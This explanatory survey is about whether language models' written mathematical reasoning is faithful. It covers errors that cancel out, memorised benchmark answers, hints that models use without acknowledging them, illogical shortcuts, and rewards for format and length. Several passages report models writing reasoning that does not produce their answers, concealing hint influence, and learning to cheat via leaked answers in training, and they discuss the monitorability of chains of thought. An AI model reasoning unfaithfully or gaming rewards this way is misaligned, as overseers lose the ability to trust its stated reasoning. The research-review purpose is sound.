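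If a quantity has the wrong sign, taking its absolute value corrects it. Rounding removes any error too small to move the value across a rounding boundary. For example, the area of a circle of radius 2 is about 12.57, and a model that takes π to be 3.2 gets 12.8, but both round to 13. When a question asks for a maximum, a model can assume without proof that the variables are equal and still get the right answer, as long as the maximum does occur where they are equal.

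In plain arithmetic, a wrong step is less likely to lead to a correct final answer, because each result usually feeds into the next. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) reports that only 1.2% of the samples in its arithmetic experiments had a wrong intermediate step and a correct final answer.

The two physics solutions whose main argument failed both answered questions that needed very little information. One question asked how many values in a certain spectrum lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that the non-zero values come in equal pairs. The two lowest non-zero values are actually about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so counting them along with zero still gave the correct answer of three. If the threshold had been 11.8, the correct count would have been two, which the model's argument could not give because equal pairs plus a single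 zero always make an odd number.

The other question asked which property of a violin changes when the player fits a mute, and whether it goes up or down. The property was a resonance frequency, but the model justified "down" by arguing that an amplitude decreases. The frequency also falls, so the answer was right.

When a process repeats in a cycle, a solver can apply it the wrong number of times and still get the right answer. Mang and colleagues describe a problem in which each round reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. The model mistook each of the three moves for a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Its answer of (−7, −1) was still correct, because every two rounds return a point to where it was, so undoing two gives the same result as undoing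 six.

This error would still lead to the right answer with some other numbers. With nine rounds, the model would undo three, and its answer would again be right because nine and three are both odd. But with four rounds and the same final position, it would undo one round and the first move of another, and get (−7, 3) instead of the correct (−7, −1).

### Errors that the model corrects

Reasoning models often write something false, notice it and correct it. Mang and colleagues tell their judge model not to treat this as an error, so a solution containing "1+1=3 wait, 1+1=2" is fine. Yeadon and colleagues instead mark the earliest false statement as an error, even if the model corrects it later. In one solution, the model claimed that a rank was 1, then several steps later correctly calculated it as d and finished with a valid argument. Under their rules, a model can try an approach and drop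 it without penalty, but a false claim made along the way counts as an error.

A retracted claim matters little to someone who wants a proof. But Yeadon and colleagues wanted to test whether other models can spot false steps, and a false step is still useful for that after it has been repaired. In a pilot study, their annotators disagreed most about how to treat exploratory reasoning.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) offers a more precise version of the lenient view. It represents a solution as a graph of statements, each linked to the statements it is derived from. The model can add, change or delete statements as it writes, and the solution contains an error if a statement in the graph is false or doesn't follow. A retracted claim therefore stops counting as an error once the model replaces it, but a false side remark still counts because it stays in the graph.

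Automatic graders can be too strict or too lenient with such reasoning. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested three process reward models, which score the steps of a solution and not only its answer. Every test solution reached the correct answer, some without errors and others after mistakes that the model writing them had corrected. The best of the three reward models judged 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the corrected ones correctly, while the worst judged 79% and 27% correctly. Yang and colleagues blame the usual training data, which is labelled on the assumption that everything after a mistake is wrong. They propose labelling a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, and as right if it fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach.

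The opposite failure comes from a common way of labelling steps automatically. A model writes several continuations from a step, and the step gets credit if they reach the correct answer. A false step therefore gets credit when a continuation corrects it and goes on to reach that answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) deals with this by having a language model look for continuations that explicitly revise the step, and removing those successes from the count.

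A model can also recover from an error without acknowledging it. Mang and colleagues gave the reflection problem to a second model, trained with a reward for sound reasoning, and it solved the problem properly by proving that two rounds cancel. It then checked its answer by running the process forwards, which the solution didn't need, and wrote the position after three rounds as (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). The next position it wrote, (−7, −1), is correct but doesn't follow from (7, 1), which would lead to (−7, 1). Mang and colleagues present this response as a flawed positive, alongside the response that undid two rounds instead of six.

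Some failed solutions also contain unacknowledged jumps. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) mainly studies how models recover from errors that the experimenters inserted, but it also examines 74 incorrect solutions that GPT-4 produced without interference. In six of them, GPT-4 tried to skip intermediate steps.

### Omitted steps and unproved lemmas

Every written solution leaves something out, so a grader has to decide which omissions matter. Wang and colleagues describe a clear case, in which Llama 3.1 70B gave the final answer to an AIME problem without any intermediate calculations.

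One problem that Mang and colleagues gave to leading models uses a triangle of numbers with 1s at both ends of every row. Each number inside a row is 1 more than the sum of the two above it, and the task is to find the last digit of the sum of row 2023. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet calculated case by case, found that a function they were tracking had the same value at 1 and 21, and asserted without proof that it was periodic, which the annotators counted as a flaw.

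The missing argument is very short, at least for the last digits of the row sums. The sum of row n + 1 is twice the sum of row n, plus n − 1, so its last digit depends only on the last digits of n and of row n's sum. Rows 1 and 21 agree in both, so the digits must repeat every 20 rows. A reader who sees this at once might call the step routine, but a stricter reader would object that neither model wrote it down and that unproved patterns can fail, as the circle problem shows.

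A true lemma used without proof raises the same difficulty. Nobody would expect a solution to prove the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means before using it. But suppose the question asks how many odd numbers there are in the row of Pascal's triangle that begins 1, 100, 4,950. A known theorem says that the answer is 2 raised to the number of 1s in the binary form of 100. That form is 1100100, which has three 1s, so the answer is 8. Both the theorem and the calculation are correct, but proving the theorem is nearly all the work of solving the problem. The error lists of Mang and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues include misapplied theorems and unproved assumptions, but the annotator must decide whether a correct theorem without a proof counts as an unproved assumption.

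The groups' stated rules differ on several of these cases.

| Case | Counted as a flaw by | Not necessarily counted by |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement that the model later corrects | Yeadon and colleagues | Mang and colleagues |
| A false statement that doesn't affect the answer | Mang and colleagues, Yeadon and colleagues | Wang and colleagues, if it is minor |
| An essential step left out | Mang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues | Yeadon and colleagues, unless a false step follows |

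Which errors a grader counts can change the measured error rate several times over. Yeadon and colleagues found a false step in 24 of 154 solutions with correct answers, or 15.6%. The rate falls to 10.4% if we leave out the eight that involved exploration or repair, and to 1.3% if we count only the two whose main argument failed. Yeadon and colleagues don't count a missing justification as an error, so a grader who does might get a rate above 15.6% from the same solutions.

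Their rule, which marks only false statements, would also lower the error counts of Mang and colleagues. Dividing by x without checking that it is nonzero asserts nothing false if x turns out to be 2, and a correct generalisation or assumption is often just a plausible claim without support. Neglected preconditions, inductive overgeneralisation and unverified assumptions make up 73 of the 131 labels, and a grader following the rule might drop many of them. Counting missing justification as an error penalises terse models most. Mang and colleagues note that o4-mini tends to leave steps out, which may have raised its share of flawed solutions.

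Even with agreed rules, people judge errors differently. In the pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error but only 43% of the time on which step was the first false one.

A grader who stops at the first error may also miss the one that ruins the proof, because models often make a small slip before a serious mistake (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026). For *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, a benchmark of university-level proofs, experts read each proof to the end. They recorded the first fatal error, which invalidates the whole argument, separately from recoverable errors, which a minor correction or some extra justification would fix.

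## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

When a model gets x = −827 from a wrong equation and then writes the correct x = 73, the 73 came from somewhere else. Cancelling or harmless errors can't explain miracle steps like this.

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the question and everything written so far. Before the model writes the first word of a solution, it has processed the whole question, which may already have settled the answer or made one answer much more likely than the others. The model can then fit the working to that answer.

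### Answers without any working

Mang and colleagues measured how often their 4-billion-parameter model could reach the correct answer without working. They made it output only a final answer and used beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations at each step, to list its 64 most likely answers. The list contained the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. For problems where the model had written a miracle step, the figure was 83%, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed positive.

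AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different numbers picked at random would include the correct one 6.4% of the time. The model does far better than that, but with 64 guesses it could do so without remembering the answer. For example, if it had worked out only that the answer was a multiple of 12, there would be 84 possibilities, and its list could include the answer 76% of the time.

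Mang and colleagues consider four explanations and arrive at memorisation by elimination. The model may have seen the problem and its answer during pretraining (the initial training on a huge amount of text) and be able to recall the answer but not a derivation. The other three explanations fit the results less well. The problems seem too hard to solve without written reasoning, because the model gets fewer than 20% of the competition problems right in a single attempt even when it can reason. The answers also seem hard to guess, because the AIME allows a thousand of them and OlympiadBench answers include formulas, intervals and functions. The model may use cues in the question to narrow the range, since its candidates differ from problem to problem in a way that suggests some relevant knowledge. But if narrowing were the main factor, the model should do much worse on OlympiadBench, where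 the possible answers are more varied, and it does about as well there.

This argument by elimination is suggestive, but it has gaps. Some OlympiadBench answers, such as the number 2, are simple enough that a model might guess them, and a model may do part of a calculation internally without remembering anything. The comparison for miracle steps may also rest on very few cases. The hand-labelled set contained 21 of them, and if those are the ones behind the 83%, the 20-point gap amounts to about four solutions. Mang and colleagues call the link to memorisation "correlational rather than causal" and accept that the other three explanations may contribute. A causal test would have to change what the model remembers without changing how hard the problem is, for instance by training two copies of a model and showing only one of them the problem and its answer.

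### Benchmark problems in the training data

It is easier to find out whether a model has seen a problem than whether it uses that memory to answer. To learn why random rewards had seemed to improve Alibaba's Qwen models, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the beginning of a benchmark problem and let them continue. One problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest of the question word for word and correctly answered 7. Nothing in those opening words suggests 2²⁴. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question.

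The table shows the share of problems for which each model, given the first 60% of the text, reproduced the rest exactly. The Qwen model is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is specialised in mathematics.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

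The last two sets appeared after the Qwen2.5 models did. Qwen's training data almost certainly contained the older problems, because if it were merely good at predicting how problems are worded, it should have completed some of the new ones too. From the same 60% of the text, Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen scored 2.0% and Llama 1.0%. The scoring leniently accepted any continuation that contained the correct answer anywhere, but the same rule applied to Llama.

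None of this proves that Qwen recalls answers instead of solving problems. In the example, after restoring the question, the model looks for the values of n and counts them. There are seven, the divisors of 24 above 1, and a model of this size could well find them. Or it may remember the working. Wu and colleagues point out that public code repositories store benchmark problems with their official solutions. A model that had memorized such a page could recite a complete and valid solution even if it could not construct one for a similar problem.

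### Fresh versions of old problems

Changing a problem tests whether a model can solve that kind of problem or has only memorized one example. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates the changes. For each problem, GPT-5 writes a template with slots for the numbers and names, a generator that fills the slots, and a program that computes the answer. The program must return the known answer when given the original numbers. New numbers then produce problems that need the same computation. Experts solved the 220 competition-level items by hand and accepted all of them.

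Sixteen models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered each problem five times. The table gives their average accuracy.

| Benchmark | Original problems | Fresh versions | Models that did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 95.2% | 1 of 16 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3% | 57.3% | 10 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 72.1% | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.5% | 70.3% | 16 of 16 |

Accuracy fell clearly only on the two sets that are both hard and widely circulated, and it fell twice as far on the older one. GSM8K's grade-school word problems are also widely circulated but are easy for these models. Beyond-AIME is at least as hard as the AIME, but far fewer people use it. The pattern was the same when Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the templates instead of GPT-5. MiniMax M2 lost 29 points on AIME 2024, and GLM-4.6 dropped from a tie for fourth place to twelfth.

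Familiarity is the most natural explanation, but each AIME year has only 30 problems. The published margins of error cover variation between models, not between problems, so a few awkward templates could affect the results more than the margins suggest. Competition setters also choose numbers that make the solution work out neatly, and random replacements may make it messier. That could account for part of the drop in both years, though it doesn't obviously explain why the 2024 drop was twice as large. Cheng and colleagues say that their method detects familiarity, and that only the training data could confirm contamination.

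The 14-point drop also doesn't measure how many solutions were unfaithful. In the two failures that the paper presents in detail, the model carried over part of the original solution, such as a square grid or a list of cases that stops at four, to a version where it no longer applied. It seems to have remembered a method and not just a number, so the written working may accurately record the method it used, even though that method doesn't fit the new version. Conversely, a model that solves both versions may still have recalled the answer to the original.

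### Hints that the model uses but doesn't mention

Outsiders can't control what a model remembers, but they can put an answer in the prompt. In the usual experiment, the model first answers a multiple-choice question normally. It then gets the same question with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the experimenter assumes that the hint influenced it. A judge then checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

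In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning acknowledges hints that change their answers. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning made models rely on hints more, they mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

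Young repeated the experiment with twelve open-weight models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer as intended in 10,276 cases, and a judge model found an acknowledgement of the hint in the model's reasoning in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. It also varied widely with the kind of hint. It was 35.5% for hints that presented the option as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, and 79.4% for hints that presented the answer as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key.

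The exact rates are not very reliable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the higher score to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Classifying the same responses in a different way raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 68.3% to 98.9%. Still, both studies found many cases in which a hint changed the answer and the reasoning didn't mention it.

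Models also mentioned the hint far more often in their reasoning than in their final replies to users. A rough keyword search found it in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A reader who sees only the final solution may therefore miss an influence that appears in the reasoning.

These questions come from general knowledge and science, and the hints are wrong. A remembered answer to a mathematics problem is more like a correct hint. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers that compared the two kinds of hint on 445 logic puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If remembered answers behave like helpful hints, models will almost never mention them. That assumption is doubtful, because a remembered answer is not in the prompt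 for the model to quote.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, however, that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. It also warns that a chain can repeat a hint that had no effect on the reasoning. Suppose a prompt says that the solutions of x² − 6x + 5 = 0 add up to 6. A model might factor the equation and find 1 and 5 without mentioning the hint. The hint may have led it to check its factors more carefully, but the factorisation still produced the answer. The chain then leaves out an influence but describes a calculation that the model used.

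### Contradictory arguments and illogical shortcuts

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning in prompts with no planted bias. One of its methods is to ask a question in both directions. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared their hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no again. Either argument might seem acceptable on its own, but the change of standard suggests that the model was biased towards "no" and produced a reason afterwards.

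Across 4,834 such pairs, GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in this systematic way on 13.5%, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short thinking budget, on 0.04%. Some contradictions may arise because rewording a question leads a model to recall different facts. But the researchers found part of the bias in the models' internal activity before the reasoning had begun.

Their other experiment used problems from the Putnam, an American university competition. They kept the 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess and collected correct solutions from six models. A judge model answered eight yes/no questions about each step, including whether the step made an obviously invalid deduction, whether it helped the solving model reach the answer and whether that model ever admitted the fault. They call a step that meets all the conditions an unfaithful illogical shortcut. They then checked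 the flagged solutions by hand.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet took such shortcuts in 13 of its 69 correct solutions (18.8%), and in 5 of 114 (4.4%) when it used extended thinking. DeepSeek-V3's rate was 3.7% (3 solutions) and DeepSeek-R1's was 1.2% (2 solutions). These counts are too small for the differences between developers to mean much, but in both pairs the model with longer reasoning took shortcuts less often.

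A typical case comes from the 2024 exam, held after the models' stated training cutoffs. The problem is to find every n for which there are positive whole numbers a, b and c with 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. Claude gave the correct answer, n = 1. It found that n = 1 works, tried a single pair of values for n = 2 without success, and wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger n, but it included no such examination in its text.

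In another of the published examples, though, the reasoning may be invalid but still faithful. A 2015 problem asks for the sum of 2ᵃ/(3ᵇ5ᶜ) over all whole-number triples (a, b, c) that can be the sides of a triangle. Claude evaluated 2 + 4 + 8 + ... as −2, using a formula that holds only when the terms shrink, and ended with the correct answer, 17/21.

That looks like a known answer with nonsense in front of it. But suppose we apply the same formula throughout. The sum over all triples comes to −1/4. The triples that can't form a triangle contribute −4/3 where a is too long, 3/14 where b is, and 5/84 where c is. Taking these away from −1/4 leaves

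−1/4 + 4/3 − 3/14 − 5/84 = 17/21

The formula gives false finite values to two divergent sums, and the errors cancel. A more advanced argument can justify the cancellation, but a solution that simply states that 2 + 4 + 8 + ... equals −2 is invalid. The solution could still accurately describe how the model got its answer, because a model that performed this calculation would get 17/21 without recalling the answer.

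Arcuschin and colleagues argue against treating these shortcuts as innocent errors. They showed Claude its own solutions in separate conversations and asked whether each step was clearly illogical. Claude flagged 17 of the 21 steps that people had confirmed as shortcuts and 88 of the other 1,240, so it can usually recognise these steps as bad. The result for whole solutions is much weaker, since Claude flagged at least one step in 53 of the 69. But even if Claude can spot an error when asked, that doesn't show that it noticed the error while writing, let alone that the answer came from something other than the written reasoning.

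A further result counts against the idea that Claude already knew the answers. The researchers had Claude solve the 13 affected problems twice more. Of the 26 new solutions, 17 contained a shortcut, and only five of those reached the right answer, compared with eight of the nine without a shortcut. If Claude had usually been using shortcuts to hide a remembered answer, most of the 17 should have been right. It seems more likely that Claude asserts what it can't derive, and that the experiment had selected the times when this worked because it started only from correct solutions.

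### Cutting the reasoning short

Another way to test whether the text matters is to remove some of it. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut off a model's chain of thought partway, made the model answer at once and checked whether it gave the same answer as with the full chain. If the answer is already the same after a tenth of the text, the model didn't need the rest to reach it. They found that Claude models depended on their chains much more for some tasks than for others.

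Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) turned this into a test for single responses, called TRACE, in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*. They cut a chain at several points, sample answers at each, and plot the average reward against the share of the chain the model has seen. The score is the area under that curve. Suppose a model that works through a problem earns average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 after seeing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its chain. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.33. A model that knows the answer nearly from the start might earn 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, for an area of about 0.98.

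Experimenters trained small Qwen models to cheat by putting the correct answer in front of each training problem, disguised as a problem number. For example, a question about triangles in a cube, whose answer is 24, began with "24." The models learned to copy the number, and they answered incorrectly when the experimenters replaced it with a wrong one.

The models still wrote out solutions, however. One problem is to count the ways to shelve two Chinese, two English and three mathematics books so that the Chinese books stay together, the English books stay together and no two mathematics books touch. The correct count is 2! × 2! × 2! × 3! = 48. The trained model wrote 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48. That product is actually 96, so the 48 didn't come from the multiplication.

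TRACE identified such responses with an F1 score near 1 in one of the mathematics experiments. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases caught, and a perfect score is 1. A 72-billion-parameter judge that read the full reasoning levelled off near 0.7. The judge relied mostly on logical errors in the text, so it could catch the false product above but would have had little evidence if the model had written the correct product.

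The method has two limits in detecting remembered benchmark answers. A model may answer early only because the problem was easy for it, so its score has to be compared with a baseline. Wang and colleagues use the model's average score before reinforcement learning, assuming it wasn't cheating then. That works for a loophole the model discovers during training, but an answer memorised in pretraining would already raise the baseline, and the comparison could miss it.

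### Corrupting the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into chains of thought. If a false intermediate result doesn't change the final answer, the model may not be using its written reasoning, or it may have corrected the mistake without writing the correction down.

Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, the written steps of a search algorithm, and the solution. Models trained on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid steps and still found a correct path. Other models, trained on steps from unrelated mazes, found correct paths about as often as those trained on correct steps, and did better on some unfamiliar kinds of mazes.

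So intermediate text can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean, perhaps by giving the model more computation before it has to answer. This may not hold for a large model writing algebra in English, because that model learned from human mathematics, where each line usually follows from earlier ones. But the result does invalidate the common inference that if reasoning text improves accuracy, it must do so through its content.

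### When the text has to carry the work

The rates of unfaithfulness in the experiments above may be a poor guide to long calculations done without a hint. Most of the experiments used questions that a model could answer without reasoning, or gave it the answer, because such tests make unfaithfulness easy to detect. But a model can do only a limited amount of computation before each token. When a problem needs a longer sequence of dependent steps than that allows, the model must write down intermediate results and read them back, so its text has to take part in the calculation.

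Some of the same studies also offer evidence that the written reasoning can produce the answer. The models that Wang and colleagues trained without a loophole needed nearly their full chains of reasoning to earn the reward. Wu and colleagues generated long arithmetic expressions from random numbers, so that no model could have seen them before. The accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models fell steadily as the number of steps grew. Since the models could not have recalled the answers, any correct ones most likely came from the working.

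The reply doesn't apply to every hard problem. A model may remember the answer to a problem that people find hard, and then it doesn't need to calculate. Even when the model does calculate in the text, it may leave out how it chose its approach. For instance, the small model that suddenly tried f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 did some real checking in writing but never explained how it arrived at that pair.

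A partly faithful chain of thought is enough for some purposes, such as catching misbehaviour. Researchers use the term monitorability for how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning text. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that chains of thought can be very informative for this purpose even when they aren't fully faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly think a chain of thought is more useful for finding reasons to reject an answer than for certifying that one is right.

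Chains of thought can also become harder to monitor, as OpenAI said in September 2026 of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. It also said that the automated graders used in training don't see the chain of thought. Hiding it from them makes sense because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks acceptable may learn to write acceptable-looking text that reveals less about how it gets its answers. But graders that don't see the reasoning can't penalise invalid steps, so a developer who wants sounder arguments has to grade the same text that monitors rely on.

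## How can formatting and length raise the reward without better mathematics?

The layout and length of a response can affect training even when no grader reads the argument. Many developers add points for layout, and a checker may reject a correct answer because of where or how the model wrote it. The GRPO formula gives each token of a long response less weight than each token of a short one.

In some of these cases, the model receives reward it shouldn't, such as points for a neatly formatted wrong answer. In others, its answers start to receive reward they should have received before, or its style changes without increasing the reward.

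### Points for layout

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward weights correct answers and tags equally, so a wrong answer with the right tags gets half the maximum. *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (2026) describes a more detailed reward for GSM8K problems. It gives 0.125 points for each correctly placed tag, 0.5 for roughly the right structure, 0.5 for exactly the right structure, 0.5 if the answer is a whole number and 2 if the answer is correct. A response with all four tags and a wrong whole number can therefore get 2 of the 4 points.

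Suppose all eight rollouts for a problem are wrong, but four of them use the tags. With an outcome reward alone, every advantage would be zero. With a point for the tags, the four rollouts that use them get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, so the model learns the layout from a problem it can't solve. This incentive ends once every rollout uses the tags, because a point that all eight receive cancels out.

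Even a small formatting bonus can have a large effect under GRPO, which ignores the scale of the rewards. *MC-GRPO* (2026) gives 2 points for an answer that matches the reference exactly and 1.5 for one that is only numerically equal. If the reference is 6, and four rollouts end in 6 and four in 6.0, the standard GRPO formula gives the first four an advantage of +1 and the others −1. These are the same advantages they would get if the first four were right and the others wrong.

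### Learning to state a readable answer

A model's measured accuracy is the share of its responses with a readable answer multiplied by the share of those answers that are correct. Training can raise either share, even without a layout bonus.

In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a reward for format alone. They trained each of six models twice with GRPO, once with an ordinary correctness reward and once with a reward of 1 for any well-formed mathematical answer, right or wrong. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and a set of AMC problems. The last column divides the gain from the format reward by the gain from the correctness reward.

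| Model | Before training | Correctness reward | Format reward | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 64.5% | 62.6% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.1% | 13.2% | 101% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (OctoThinker) | 18.7% | 38.7% | 30.4% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B (Mathstral) | 23.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% | 44% |

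For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the two rewards worked about equally well over the first 15 training steps, which produced roughly 85% of the improvement. After that, the model trained with the format reward barely improved, even after 100 steps.

A separate test of the same model on MATH-500 helps explain the gain. Before training, 87.3% of its answers were well formed and 61.7% were correct. Assuming that only well-formed answers could count as correct, about 71% of them were right. The format reward raised the well-formed share to 96.3%, but the proportion of those answers that were right rose only to about 73%. The correctness reward raised that proportion to about 78%. By this rough estimate, the increase in well-formed answers accounts for three-quarters of the gain from the format reward and less than half of the gain from the correctness reward.

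Memorised benchmark answers don't seem to explain the result. On three benchmarks that Xin and colleagues consider free of leaked problems, the same model rose from 5.2% to 14.6% with the format reward and to 16.3% with the correctness reward. But the benchmark averages come from one response per problem, and the AIME's 30 problems make up a third of the weight, so differences of two or three points mean little. The Llama and Mistral models got only about half of the gain from format, so the Qwen results are a poor guide to models in general.

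How much formatting can raise the reward also depends on how well the starting model handles its prompt. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen models before reinforcement learning with different templates, the fixed text that surrounds a question. Across five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy was 0.0% with DeepSeek-R1's template, 26.5% with Qwen's own and 38.2% with none. The 1.5-billion-parameter version averaged 7.9%, 24.2% and 33.1%, respectively.

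Liu and colleagues then trained the smaller model. With a suitable set of problems, it reached about 40% from every template. A team that started from DeepSeek's template would therefore report a gain of about 32 points, and one that started from the bare question would report about 7, though their models would end up equally accurate. Liu and colleagues conclude that the template destroys an ability that training then rebuilds. The scores alone don't show how much of the initial loss came from unreadable answers rather than responses that never tackled the question.

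### The same answers under different extractors

The clearest way to separate a format gain from a better answer is to score the same responses with a different answer extractor. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) did this for released models trained with RLVR and their base models. On one science question, Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the model trained from it put B in a box. Both were right, but an extractor that reads only the box would mark the first wrong.

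On 500 such questions, training appeared to raise accuracy by 30.6 points when the extractor read only boxed answers. With a second extractor, which also reads answers stated outside the box, the gain on the same responses was 9.8 points. The other 20.8 points, 68% of the reported gain, came from moving answers into the box. Even 9.8 was probably too high, because the gain was only 1.0 point with a third extractor, which takes the option letter from the text when there is no box.

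Lyu repeated the comparison for four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics. The average reported gain was 22.5 points, only 4.0 of which remained with the either-place extractor, so format accounted for 82% of the reported gain. When language models read the responses instead, the share was 77%. For a pair of 32-billion-parameter models it was 2.1%, because the larger base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked. Lyu used his own prompts and applied some of the extractors to benchmarks they weren't designed for, so the 82% isn't an estimate for any published result.

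In mathematics, Lyu found almost no format gain with the box-only extractors. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, 96% to 97% of the answers that the either-place extractor could read were in boxes, both before and after training. This seems to conflict with the findings of Xin and colleagues, and with a 2025 experiment by Shao and colleagues, which Lyu cites. Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B just for producing a box, and its MATH-500 score rose by 13.8 points, about half the gain from rewarding correct answers.

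The definitions may explain part of the conflict. Lyu's format gain covers answers the model had already stated in a place that one extractor misses. If a base model rambles until it runs out of space without stating an answer, every extractor marks it wrong, so once it learns to finish through training, the improvement counts as a gain in answers. In one of Lyu's pilot tests, with a different prompt, the base model gave no readable answer in 45% of its responses to a general-knowledge benchmark, and most of the gain there came from stating an answer at all. Something similar may have happened in the experiments with format rewards.

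A model that learns to put its correct answers in the box is not exploiting the checker, since those answers already deserved the reward. Learning to finish its responses is a real improvement for anyone who uses the model. But neither is evidence of better mathematics, and a rising accuracy curve doesn't show which of the three caused it.

### Habits that suit one checker

According to Lyu, Xiaomi's report on its MiMo model observes that the first steps of reinforcement learning mainly taught the model to suit the answer extractor. A model trained this way may score badly with a different extractor. One public extractor looks for a line that begins with "Answer:". In most of the comparisons where Lyu could read both models' answers, it scored the trained models at exactly 0%, because they had learned to put their answers in boxes.

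Training with a checker can teach a model which notation to use, as well as where to put its answer. In *TinyV* (2025), Xu, Li and colleagues examined 226,000 responses with boxed answers that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected. Two judge models agreed that 38.5% of the responses were correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. Most of the correct answers were rejected because they or the reference answers contained ordinary words. The next most common cause was formatting, such as missing spaces, followed by notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

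Suppose the reference answer is the interval (2, ∞) and four of eight rollouts are correct. Two write the interval and two write x > 2, which the checker rejects. The two accepted rollouts get an advantage of +1.73. The two rejected correct ones get −0.58, the same as the four wrong ones, so the update discourages their mathematics along with their notation. Similarly, a checker that compares words would favour answers written in the same language as the reference. A model that adapts to the checker gets the reward its correct solutions deserve, but its rising score partly measures how well it has learned which form of answer the checker accepts.

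Models don't learn these preferences completely. When Xu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of rollouts on average. Early on, it marked every rollout wrong for 50% of the problems, compared with 35% for the judge models. The gap in how many problems gave a useful training signal narrowed later, which may mean that the models had learned the accepted notation, or just that they solved more problems and so had more chances to write an answer the checker accepts.

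### Why GRPO favours long wrong answers

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer throughout training, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues trace part of such growth to a division in the GRPO formula. GRPO averages the training signal over the tokens of each response before it averages over the group, so each token gets

weight per token = advantage of the response / number of tokens in the response

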